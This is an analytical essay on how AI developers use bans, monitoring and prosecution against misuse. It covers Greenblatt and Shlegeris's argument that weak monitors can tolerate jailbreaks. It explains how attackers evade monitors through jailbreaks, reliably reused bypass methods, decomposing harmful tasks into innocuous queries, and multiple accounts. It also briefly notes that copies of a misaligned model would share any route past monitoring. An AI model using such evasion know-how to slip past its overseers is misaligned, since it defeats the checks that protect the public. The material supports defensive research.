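# Where bans and prosecution fail against people who misuse AI

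## How bans and prosecution are meant to stop misuse

Companies that build AI models forbid certain uses of their models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibits threats, terrorism, weapons development and other illicit activity, as well as attempts to bypass its safeguards. Under its *Usage Policies*, OpenAI monitors use and may withhold access where it believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

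A developer can enforce such rules in two ways. It can block a request before the user gets a harmful answer, or it can act after the misuse by closing the user's account, suing or telling the police. The state can then prosecute. Developers cite this second approach, after-the-fact enforcement, when they argue that their safeguards need not stop every attempt.

Developers usually block misuse in several layers. According to Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a post for the research group GovAI, they commonly train the model on examples of requests it should decline, and filter both what users type and what the model produces. People get past these layers with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests. Clifford notes that users jailbroke GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model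 of 2023, within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages: a person gets hold of a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces consequences while the victims receive remedies. Measures at the first stage tend to be the bluntest because they affect everyone. A model that produces no text about violence is useless to a novelist as well as to someone planning an attack. A sanction at the last stage affects only people who misused the model or whom the provider wrongly takes for misusers. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer the later measures where these work. They think the case for restricting capabilities is strongest when the possible harm is very large, when the later measures work poorly, or when a developer can aim the restriction narrowly.

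This kind of enforcement also depends on the model being hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's servers. Users reach it through an account or an API key, a secret string that lets software use the model and identifies the account to bill. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can log it, refuse it or cut the user off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Clifford reports that a user can often disable the filters on such a model by changing a few lines of code, and that one study undid the safety training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight series, for under $200. After release, the developer has no reliable way to see what people do with the model, and it can't close a user's account or give the police a log.

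### From the request to the courtroom

One case from 2026 followed most of this sequence. In March, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about a girlfriend who had just left him. According to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*, investigators said his messages became increasingly specific plans to assault and kill her.

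The sequence starts with a harmful request, which the model either answers or refuses. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of one refusal, in which ChatGPT would not help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. A user who is refused can give up, go elsewhere or try a jailbreak. Zhou doesn't seem to have needed a jailbreak, since he was confiding in the chatbot more than asking it for help.

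The next step is to flag possible misuse. A monitor is an automated system that scores queries or accounts for signs of misuse, so that they can be blocked or reviewed by a person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists among the company's monitors classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. It adds that a single message may look harmless when a pattern across several conversations does not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also receives reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Tips also come from other companies.

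OpenAI says its human reviewers read a flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the person meant. The reviewers can dismiss the case, pass it up for closer examination or find a violation. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, recounts how Zhou's chats went from an automated flag to human review.

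Providers usually punish misuse with a ban, but some penalties are lighter. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it will warn users who try to generate child sexual abuse material, suspend their access for 24 hours, and permanently ban them for repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats that fixate on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several of them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect new ones. Banned users can appeal.

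In a small share of cases, the provider also makes a referral, which means reporting the user to police or another authority. OpenAI's stated threshold is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Huxiu notes that US law permits a provider to disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard, which leaves much to the company's judgement. OpenAI's staff have disagreed about how to use it. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting at which investigators pushed for far more referrals than the 15 to 30 or so the company typically made each year. The legal team argued for users' privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that a police visit can cause a young person and their family.

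OpenAI has since claimed over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than six times the top of the old yearly range. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that there is no breakdown by outcome. It is therefore unclear how many referrals led to an arrest, or even to a visit.

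Providers report child abuse material separately, and far more often, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews the reports and sends them on to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. OpenAI may file several reports on one user or one image, so this figure is not a count of offenders.

Investigators then need evidence that ties the conversations to a person and to an offence. They can ask a provider for account data or for the content of conversations. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for account data and disclosed data in 146 cases. It received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62 cases. These requests came from all kinds of investigations, including ones that began without a referral. US agencies can also ask a provider to preserve a user's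 data for 90 days while they prepare the legal paperwork, according to Anthropic's report on government requests.

Six days before Zhou's arrest, the FBI gave the county sheriff's office two months of his chat history. Detectives compared the chats with threatening messages the woman had received from temporary phone numbers, according to La Nación's *OpenAI alertó al FBI por un hombre de Florida*. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* reports that deputies arrested Zhou on 29 May, Goldman Sachs fired him, and he pleaded guilty on 13 August to three charges that carried up to 25 years in prison. Under a plea deal, the judge withheld a felony conviction and imposed eight years of probation.

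This was close to an ideal case for enforcement. Zhou wrote out his intentions at length and also threatened the victim directly, so prosecutors did not have to rely only on what he told a chatbot. But a person who wants one piece of technical help has no reason to explain what it is for. It is also unclear what the arrest prevented, because Zhou had claimed in his messages to own a rifle, but his lawyer told the court that he owned no firearms.

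### What has to go right

The sequence depends on five conditions:

1. Somebody notices the misuse.
2. Somebody ties it to a person, and not only to an account.
3. The provider or the police can reach that person.
4. The penalty matters to that person.
5. All this happens before the harm is complete.

Bans and prosecution stop misuse only when all five conditions hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each condition held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about six cases out of ten (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59). The nine in ten is only an illustration; nobody has published measured rates for all five.

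Zhou's case mostly met the conditions. He lived and worked where a county sheriff could reach him, and he had a career to lose. Deputies got to him before he carried out the attack he had described, but only after he had been stalking and harassing his former girlfriend.

Deactivating the attacker's account did not prevent the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated tools had flagged the account in June 2025 for graphic descriptions of gun violence, and several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. Harrison Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the leaders decided against it and deactivated the account. The user opened a new one and later killed eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school.

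There was plenty of time to act here, but the response stopped at the account and did not reach the person using it. It is impossible to know whether a police visit would have stopped the attack. OpenAI says it would refer the same account to police today, according to Mint, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. Still, the decision not to report was harder than it looks in hindsight. Mint also describes a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT role-play the shooting of his classmates and uploaded a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him either, and the employees who discussed the case know of no violence by him since. A reporting threshold low enough to catch the first user would very likely have sent police to the teenager too.

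Organised groups pose a different problem, because the person using an account may not be the one running the scam. Earlier in 2026, a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a scam operation based in Cambodia, and the company banned a network of accounts that it traced to a probable province. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) also reports signs in the chats that some of those involved may have been trafficking victims working under duress. OpenAI says the conversations do not establish what happened to any individual. If the signs are right, though, tracing an account to its user could lead police to someone held captive without helping them catch the organiser.

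Enforcement is expected to work on human users in particular because investigators can trace their legal identities and police can arrest them. Most people also have something to lose, such as a job, savings or their freedom, which gives them a reason to hold back before the police get involved.

### Incapacitation and deterrence

Bans and prosecution are meant to stop misuse in two ways, incapacitation and deterrence. Incapacitation removes a person's means of doing more harm. Deterrence prevents an act by making people expect punishment, so it can work even on people who have not yet done anything.

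A ban can incapacitate someone without deterring him. If a pub landlord bars a man for starting fights, the man can't start another one in that pub, but the ban may not have made him afraid to fight. He might start one there tonight if the doorman failed to recognise him, or he might go to the pub next door.

An account ban works in much the same way, though at Tumbler Ridge it failed even to incapacitate the user, who opened a new account. Anderljung and Hazell list loss of access, together with legal punishment, among measures that aim to deter. Elsewhere they treat reducing a flagged user's access as a restriction on capability. That description seems to fit a plain ban better, since losing an account matters little to someone who can open another. A court can restrict and deter at once. Zhou must wear an ankle monitor for two years, may not carry weapons and may not contact his former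 girlfriend, all of which limit what he can do. His eight years of probation are meant to deter him.

Very few banned users end up in court. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The newer figure is not a count of dangerous people, because it covers breaches of all the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, and one person can hold many accounts. Some bans were also mistakes, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them after receiving 398,000 appeals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many bans end in prosecution, but OpenAI says that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) similarly says that OpenAI bans the accounts of organised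 networks and, where appropriate, shares what it has learned with partners. The ban is the only penalty for most of these users, and it protects others only until the user finds another account or model.

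## The argument that misuse safeguards can tolerate jailbreaks

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its model did not reliably refuse dangerous requests. It could do this by making bans hard to escape and backing them with prosecution. A ban that a user can escape by opening another account is a poor substitute for reliable refusal.

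Researchers call a model adversarially robust if it follows its rules even when someone is trying to make it break them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that the models of the time fell well short of this, and that ten years of research had brought only slow progress. They proposed working around the problem, since a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker who needs hundreds of answers if the company is likely to notice at least one of his requests.

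### A separate endpoint for biology

Greenblatt and Shlegeris's main example is bioterrorism. They imagine that a small team without leading experts would get stuck while trying to make a biological weapon, and that a chatbot could help by giving advice that human experts would refuse to give. They assume that the team would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, spread over at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands.

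Under this plan, the company leaves biology, especially virology, out of its main model's training data, then checks that the model contains little knowledge of the subject. If the company is content to offer no help with biology, it can stop there. Otherwise, it trains a second model on the excluded data and offers it through a separate endpoint, an interface with its own access rules.

Customers of this endpoint have to prove who they are, for instance by submitting a passport. This makes it hard for one person to hold several accounts, and it lets the police identify a customer who misuses the model. The endpoint also costs more, perhaps five times as much, so that people use the ordinary model when it is good enough. The company trains the biology model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but it only needs to refuse about as reliably as GPT-4 or Claude 2 did. The authors don't consider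 this training essential.

The safeguards rely much more on monitoring. Several AI models together check queries and answers for signs of bioterrorism and attempted jailbreaks. The company deliberately makes these monitors different from one another, so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. Experts in biology then read the queries that the monitors together rank as most suspicious, perhaps the top 1%, and may read some others at random. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user, refers them to the FBI and considers suing for breach of contract. It may also temporarily ban the user's close associates. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a permanent ban, even if its purpose is unknown.

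Before relying on these safeguards, the company would test them with red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The safeguards should be very likely to detect a team of biologists and AI experts that sends about 50 varied bioterrorism queries, even if the team knows their general design.

Companies have since built parts of this. OpenAI launched a specialised biology model in April 2026 for vetted business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A second scheme covers biological work with OpenAI's general models. Its application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires a verifiable identity and institutional affiliation, and its terms allow OpenAI to suspend access and go to court. Both schemes vet organisations, which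 then decide which of their staff get access, whereas Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted to check individuals. OpenAI has also not moved biology out of its general models, which it still promotes for life sciences research.

Anthropic has adopted an optional part of the plan. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had suggested this for queries that look suspicious but not suspicious enough for a human to read. They noted as a drawback that it gives users some room to experiment against the safeguards.

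### How weak monitors could catch almost everyone

This plan can work even if the monitors miss nearly all harmful queries. Suppose the company can afford to have people read only 0.1% of all queries, and the ensemble of monitors has only a 5% chance of selecting any given harmful query for review as part of that 0.1%. This probability is the detection rate, d.

An attacker who sends one harmful query escapes notice 95% of the time. If each query is a fresh gamble, an attacker who sends two escapes with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and an attacker who sends n escapes with probability (1 − d)^n. The chance that the company catches him at least once is therefore:

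1 − (1 − d)^n

If the company has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt (d = 0.05) and the attacker makes 100 attempts (n = 100), his chance of escaping is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The company catches him the other 99.4% of the time because it needs to detect only one attempt.

The result is quite sensitive to the detection rate, d. If d is 1%, the company catches only 63% of attackers who send a hundred queries. Detection also depends on the human reviewers. If 5% of harmful queries reach the experts and they recognise only half of those, d is 2.5% and the share of attackers caught drops to 92%.

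Human reviewers could easily miss some misuse. On an endpoint that handles a million queries, the 0.1% selected for review comes to a thousand, and an attacker who sent a hundred queries would account for about five of those. The rest would come mostly from legitimate biologists, some of whom work on dangerous viruses for good reasons. The company could have people read more queries, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that catching a larger share of misuse can mean flagging too many harmless queries, slowing the service down or spending too much.

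### Why cybercrime gets a looser standard

Greenblatt and Shlegeris would tolerate far more misuse in cybercrime than in bioterrorism. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living. Unless a model is vastly better than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. A single criminal who gets past the monitors makes an existing problem slightly worse, so the company can concentrate on limiting the total harm. If the goal is to keep damage below $100 million, Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest it might be enough to keep the number of cybercrime queries from exceeding 100,000, whereas a few hundred bioterrorism queries could be too many.

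The safeguards against hacking are correspondingly weaker. A company probably can't remove hacking ability from its main model, so it has to monitor all its ordinary traffic. Cheap monitors check everything, more expensive ones check a sample and whatever already looks suspicious, and people read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. The company might not be able to demand identification from every customer, so banned users could come back. In that case, Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose that the company estimate the total damage and start requiring identification if it passes some threshold.

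Their numbers imply $1,000 of damage per query. That may be a fair guess for routine fraud, but an average hides the rare intrusion that shuts down a hospital. A count of queries is also a poorer measure of harm when one instruction can set an AI agent working for hours. The looser standard therefore makes sense for crimes that do their damage in many small amounts, but much less for an attack on a single important target.

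### What the 99.4% depends on

The formula gives 99.4% only if the attacker needs about a hundred queries. Greenblatt, who says he is not a biosecurity expert, concedes that the whole disagreement might depend on whether 30 or fewer really good answers would be enough. The attacker also has to send his queries under one stable identity, because a company has no reason to add up the queries of ten customers who ask ten questions each. The police must be able to reach him, because otherwise detection leads to a ban at most. The model must also be hosted, since the authors say their approach does nothing about open-weight models.

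The formula also requires the misses to be independent. Multiplying 0.95 by itself a hundred times is correct only if monitors that miss a user's first query are no more likely than before to miss the next one.

This is doubtful, because the same person sends all the queries. Someone who finds a method that reliably defeats the monitors will keep using it, so they will miss his hundredth query as well as his first. If 10% of attackers have such a method, the monitors can't catch more than 90% of attackers, however many queries each one sends.

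A company could easily overlook this in testing. Suppose the detection rate is zero for a tenth of attackers and 5.6% for everyone else. The average is still about 5%, as in the original calculation, but the company now catches about 90% of attackers instead of 99.4%. Out of 200 attackers, it misses about 21 instead of one.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that their approach fails if a user can jailbreak the main model and also consistently get past the monitors. They hope this will be very hard, because the user has to defeat several different monitors and can't make many attempts before the company bans them.

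Nobody seems to have published a test of this hope on real misuse monitors, but research on other tasks gives some reason for doubt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more of the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure can't be used in the formula for monitors, because these were exam questions and nobody was trying to fool the models, but it suggests that a company won't get independent monitors just by buying them from different suppliers.

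*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, cites a similar result from Ron and colleagues. Combining different models made their failures less correlated, but it gained less than half of the reliability that full independence would have given. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that some known jailbreak methods work on many public models. An attacker may therefore be able to start with a method that already works, without experimenting where the company could ban him for it.

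One of the company's two ways to limit the damage is to learn quickly from the jailbreaks it does see. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took a single example of each of several types of jailbreak, had an AI model write many variations, and trained a filter on them. The filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. It turned away only slightly more harmless requests. This should work well against a method that spreads from user to user, but someone has to notice an example first. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. If a careful team keeps its method to itself, the company may never get an example to learn from.

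The other is random reading, which Greenblatt and Shlegeris mention only in passing. They suggest that experts might always read at least a few queries from each user, whether or not the monitors flag them. That could break the 90% ceiling, since the random sample could still include harmful queries from an attacker who fools every monitor. If a tenth of a user's queries are harmful and an expert reads three at random, there is a 27% chance that at least one is harmful. That is far below 99.4%, and the expert still has to recognise the query as harmful, but it's much better than zero. It is also affordable on an expensive endpoint with few customers, though it wouldn't be on ChatGPT.

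### Two hundred attackers

Even if the misses are independent, 99.4% is the chance of catching one particular attacker. If 200 people try, the chance that the company catches all of them is 0.994^200, or about 30%. That leaves about a 70% chance that at least one gets through, and a single attacker with a biological weapon may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise this objection themselves and reply that the company should change course once it sees that many people are attempting misuse. If the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, they say, the company should either shut the endpoint down or make its monitoring substantially more reliable, for example by paying for more human review.

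If the attackers come one after another, this is a better answer than it may look. The fourth investigation would trigger the rule, and the chance that the company misses someone before catching four people is about 2%. A modest improvement in monitoring, from a detection rate of 5% to 8%, would also cut the chance that any of the 200 gets through from 70% to about 5%.

But the attackers might not come one after another. A new model could attract many of them in the same month, and some could finish before the FBI had opened its fourth case. The company would also have to know how many cases were open, which the FBI might not want to tell it. The reply also depends on independence as much as the original calculation does. If a tenth of attackers can reliably defeat the monitors, the chance of missing someone before the fourth catch rises from 2% to about 36%, and better monitoring then helps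 only if it defeats their method. A company whose monitors miss everyone will also have no open investigations, so the number of cases can't distinguish it from a company whose model nobody is trying to misuse.

Events in 2026 suggest that it is also hard to decide what counts as an attempt to build a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of the cases, working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, which is close to what Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend. But it also said that it could not assert that the scientists meant any harm. There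 were more than three cases, but perhaps none would count as an attempt to build a weapon. A company with a commercial reason to keep its endpoint open could therefore do so for a long time without reaching the limit.

### O'Gara's case for robust models

The proposal began as a reply to the AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that the field should put more effort into making models robust. He wrote that models can't yet refuse reliably and that misuse of more capable ones could be catastrophic. He thought the problem remained even with monitoring, because monitors are AI models too and attackers can fool them. One of his examples was a 2017 study by Warren He and colleagues, which tested three defences that each combined several weaker ones. An attacker who adapted to the combination could defeat all three.

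In the exchange that followed, O'Gara liked the overall plan but questioned Greenblatt about its cost. He pointed out that every safeguard benefits from robust monitors except having people read every query. He then estimated the cost of that reading for a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription. If a customer sends ten queries a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, a reviewer spends an hour and a quarter on them each month. That costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour, which is nearly the whole subscription. Monitors that could safely discard 99% of queries would cut this cost by 99%, but O'Gara noted that attacks on detection systems often succeed half the time or every time.

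Greenblatt replied that the company didn't need monitors that good. He used the 99.4% calculation to argue that it only had to read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries and catch one in every twenty harmful queries that way. He also doubted that the success rates O'Gara had quoted came from attackers who faced an ensemble and couldn't keep experimenting.

O'Gara accepted this about the study he had cited, but said that others had done about as well against models such as Claude, which combined several defences. As far as he knew, Anthropic was not then banning users who attempted misuse, so that part of the plan was untested, and he expected it to help a lot. He also thought Claude 2 could probably meet Greenblatt's standard. He still worried about the future, because models that accept images are harder to defend than text-only models, and attackers might learn to get past monitors more than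 95% of the time. Greenblatt answered that, in biology at least, a monitor can usually recognise a dangerous answer from its text alone, so some of the monitors could ignore the images.

By the end, their views were close. O'Gara agreed that simple monitoring might be cheap and fairly effective. Greenblatt agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably, though he thought the company could probably manage without them, and he added that a realistic red team could prove him wrong. O'Gara's last point was that nobody had publicly built or tested any of these defences, so arguing from hypothetical numbers could resolve only so much.

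Greenblatt seems to be right that a monitor can miss most harmful queries and still be useful. But O'Gara's concern still applies in a different form, because when attackers can reliably fool a monitor, its misses depend on one another. If each attacker sends a hundred harmful queries, a monitor that catches 5% of everyone's queries will catch 99.4% of attackers. A monitor that catches half of the queries from nine attackers in ten, and none from the tenth, will catch only 90% of attackers, although it detects nine times as many queries. Robustness therefore still matters, mainly because it makes it harder for any attacker to reduce their detection rate to zero.

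### Why the argument does not extend to misaligned AI

Greenblatt and Shlegeris limit their argument to misuse by human users and set aside misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. They expect the two problems to have mostly separate solutions, but they think similar monitoring could help with AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developer.

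Bans and prosecution carry over much less well to cases where the model itself is the danger. A company can ban a human attacker and keep serving everyone else, but a dangerous model is also serving all the other customers, so the developer would have to retrain it, restrict it or withdraw it. The police can't arrest a model, and it has no career or liberty to lose in the way that a person does. The assumption that monitors miss attacks independently is also harder to defend, because every copy of a model has the same parameters, and a way past the monitors that works for one copy will probably work for the others.

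## Harms that need few queries or finish before review

In Redwood Research's example, the 99.4% chance of catching an attacker applies to someone who sends a hundred harmful queries. If an attacker needs only five queries, and the company still has an independent 5% chance of detecting each one, its chance of catching him falls to 23%.

The same formula shows how good the monitors would have to be. To catch 99% of attackers, the company needs 1 − (1 − d)^n = 0.99, which gives:

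d = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

| Harmful queries sent (n) | Chance of catching the attacker if d = 5% | Detection rate needed to catch 99% of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 5 | 23% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |

The company would have to raise its detection rate from 5% to 14% against an attacker who sends 30 queries. Better monitors or more human reviewers might achieve that. It would have to detect 60% of harmful queries against an attacker who sends five, and 99% against one who sends a single query. But a monitor that good could block the query, which would give the company the reliable safeguards that Greenblatt and Shlegeris were trying to do without.

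The table also slightly overstates the company's chance of stopping an attacker, because it counts him as caught even if the monitors flag only his last query. If people review queries after the model has answered them, he already has every answer by then. Only a flag on one of the first n − 1 queries can stop him in time, so the figure for five queries drops from 23% to 19%, and the figure for one query drops to zero. The company may still punish someone for a single harmful query, but too late to prevent him from using the answer.

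### What a pattern of use can reveal

A provider can look for patterns across queries, such as accounts that send far more than ordinary customers do, the same wording in thousands of requests, or groups of accounts that start and stop at the same times. None of these proves that anyone is doing harm, but several together are stronger evidence than one alone.

Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and such a person is twice as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the odds from one in a million to one in 500,000. If each further question is independent evidence, each doubles the odds. After twenty questions the odds are about even, but after five they are still only about one in 31,000. A company that investigated everyone who had asked five such questions would spend nearly all its time on innocent people.

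Large operations leave plenty of this evidence. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude at their peak, using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, to train Alibaba's models on the answers. They added the same prompt to each request. In another case, a network of deceptive dating apps used Claude to produce about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange, but it is hard to send that many messages without standing out.

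A few requests don't stand out in this way. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a customer of a reseller relay who had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind smallpox and mpox. The work took about an hour. The relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so the application was a small part of its traffic. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the application because the research was dual-use, meaning it could serve good or harmful ends, and the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus.

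Anthropic traced the relay's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. A scientist using his own account would not have had that link, and an hour spent on a grant application looks like what many other scientists do with Claude. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in any of its biology cases intended harm, and writing a grant application is many steps removed from making a weapon. The case is therefore better evidence of how much expert work someone can do in an hour than of how much harm they can do in that time.

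A Russian procurement case involved far more requests, but most of them were just as hard to recognise. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with civilian and military uses. Anthropic believes the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. It calls the requests "individually mundane" and says this makes such activity particularly hard to identify. If a monitor has no chance of recognising any of the requests, more of them don't help it, because when d is zero, 1 − (1 − d)^n is zero however large n is.

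Even so, the manager left evidence by also having Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the effort as a way around European trade controls. Monitoring only the supplier searches would have given little evidence of their purpose, but monitoring the briefings as well could have revealed it.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a technical paper from October 2026, formally distinguishes direct harm, where at least one message reveals the harmful aim by itself, from cases where the aim can be inferred only from several messages taken together. The paper also notes that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance, so a developer can't just give the monitor a list of combinations to look for.

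### Monitors that keep a user's history

If the evidence is spread over several conversations, the obvious remedy is to let the monitor see all of them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, originally titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.

One example is the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other things, he had asked ChatGPT about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, questions many people ask for ordinary reasons. He had not directly asked how to build a bomb.

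In the benchmark, the attacker has a weak AI model that will answer anything and a much more capable one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless, sends these to the strong model, and combines the answers. The weak model stands in for a person who lacks the knowledge to do the task alone.

Testing this required difficult questions that were dangerous enough for a well-guarded model to refuse. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing exam questions to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

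When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. With the best version of the divided approach, the attacker got 50.6% right, compared with 18.7% for the most successful conventional jailbreak. The approach helped much less with models that seldom refused, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which answered 78% correctly when asked directly and 81% when the attacker divided the questions.

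The attacker could make at most twelve calls to the strong model for each question. If a company detected 5% of calls, it would notice someone who made twelve about 46% of the time. But 5% is probably too high for queries chosen to look harmless. On the other hand, answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than completing a dangerous project, and the attacker could get some answers right by guessing.

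Brown and colleagues then measured how well monitors could tell harmful queries from harmless ones. They used AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A standard filter scored only 0.60 on the divided queries. After training on examples of the same attack, it reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks after similar training.

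The researchers next gave monitors a record of each user's most suspicious queries, up to 30, from histories of 10 to 400 queries. The smaller monitoring model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.79, and a larger one's rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The history helped more when the model was good enough to make sense of it. But the monitors still flagged many more innocent users when harmful queries were a small share of an attacker's traffic. The shortest history tested was ten queries, so the test provides little evidence about someone who sends three.

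The method also depends on the provider being able to trace all of a person's queries to one stable account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might use several accounts, but they argue that opening them takes time and money and may attract attention. They suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain.

A later monitor avoids part of this problem by combining evidence from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a group contains enough suspicious activity, a language model examines the requests together to determine whether they belong to one attack.

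In a test on simulated hacking campaigns hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns, while the best comparable ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both wrongly stopped 1.47% of harmless conversations, which would mean 14,700 mistakes per million. The new monitor's advantage was smaller than in a test with only ten times as many harmless conversations, and a real provider's harmless traffic is likely to outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one.

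This design also works much better against campaigns than against single requests. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Accumulated activity can trigger a review only when a group contains a minimum number of earlier conversations that each look somewhat suspicious. Someone who has fewer conversations than that, and whose requests resemble nobody else's, can trigger a review only if one request looks suspicious enough by itself.

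### Which harms really need only a few answers

An intimate deepfake, a realistic fake sexual image of a real person, takes only one successful output, so once the model produces it, the company has no further queries to catch before the harm begins. The person who made it can post it within minutes, and banning them the next day doesn't take it out of circulation. A ban may still protect the next victim, and the threat of prosecution may discourage some people from trying.

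For biological weapons, Greenblatt and Shlegeris assumed a long exchange because they didn't see why a model could answer such a broad and difficult question in a single reply. But they also described two ways 30 or fewer answers might be enough. A model might supply an exceptionally good high-level idea, or it might act as a much better search engine and direct the attacker to exactly the right source. They thought neither would probably help much.

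The best evidence on how much help beginners need comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the procedure.

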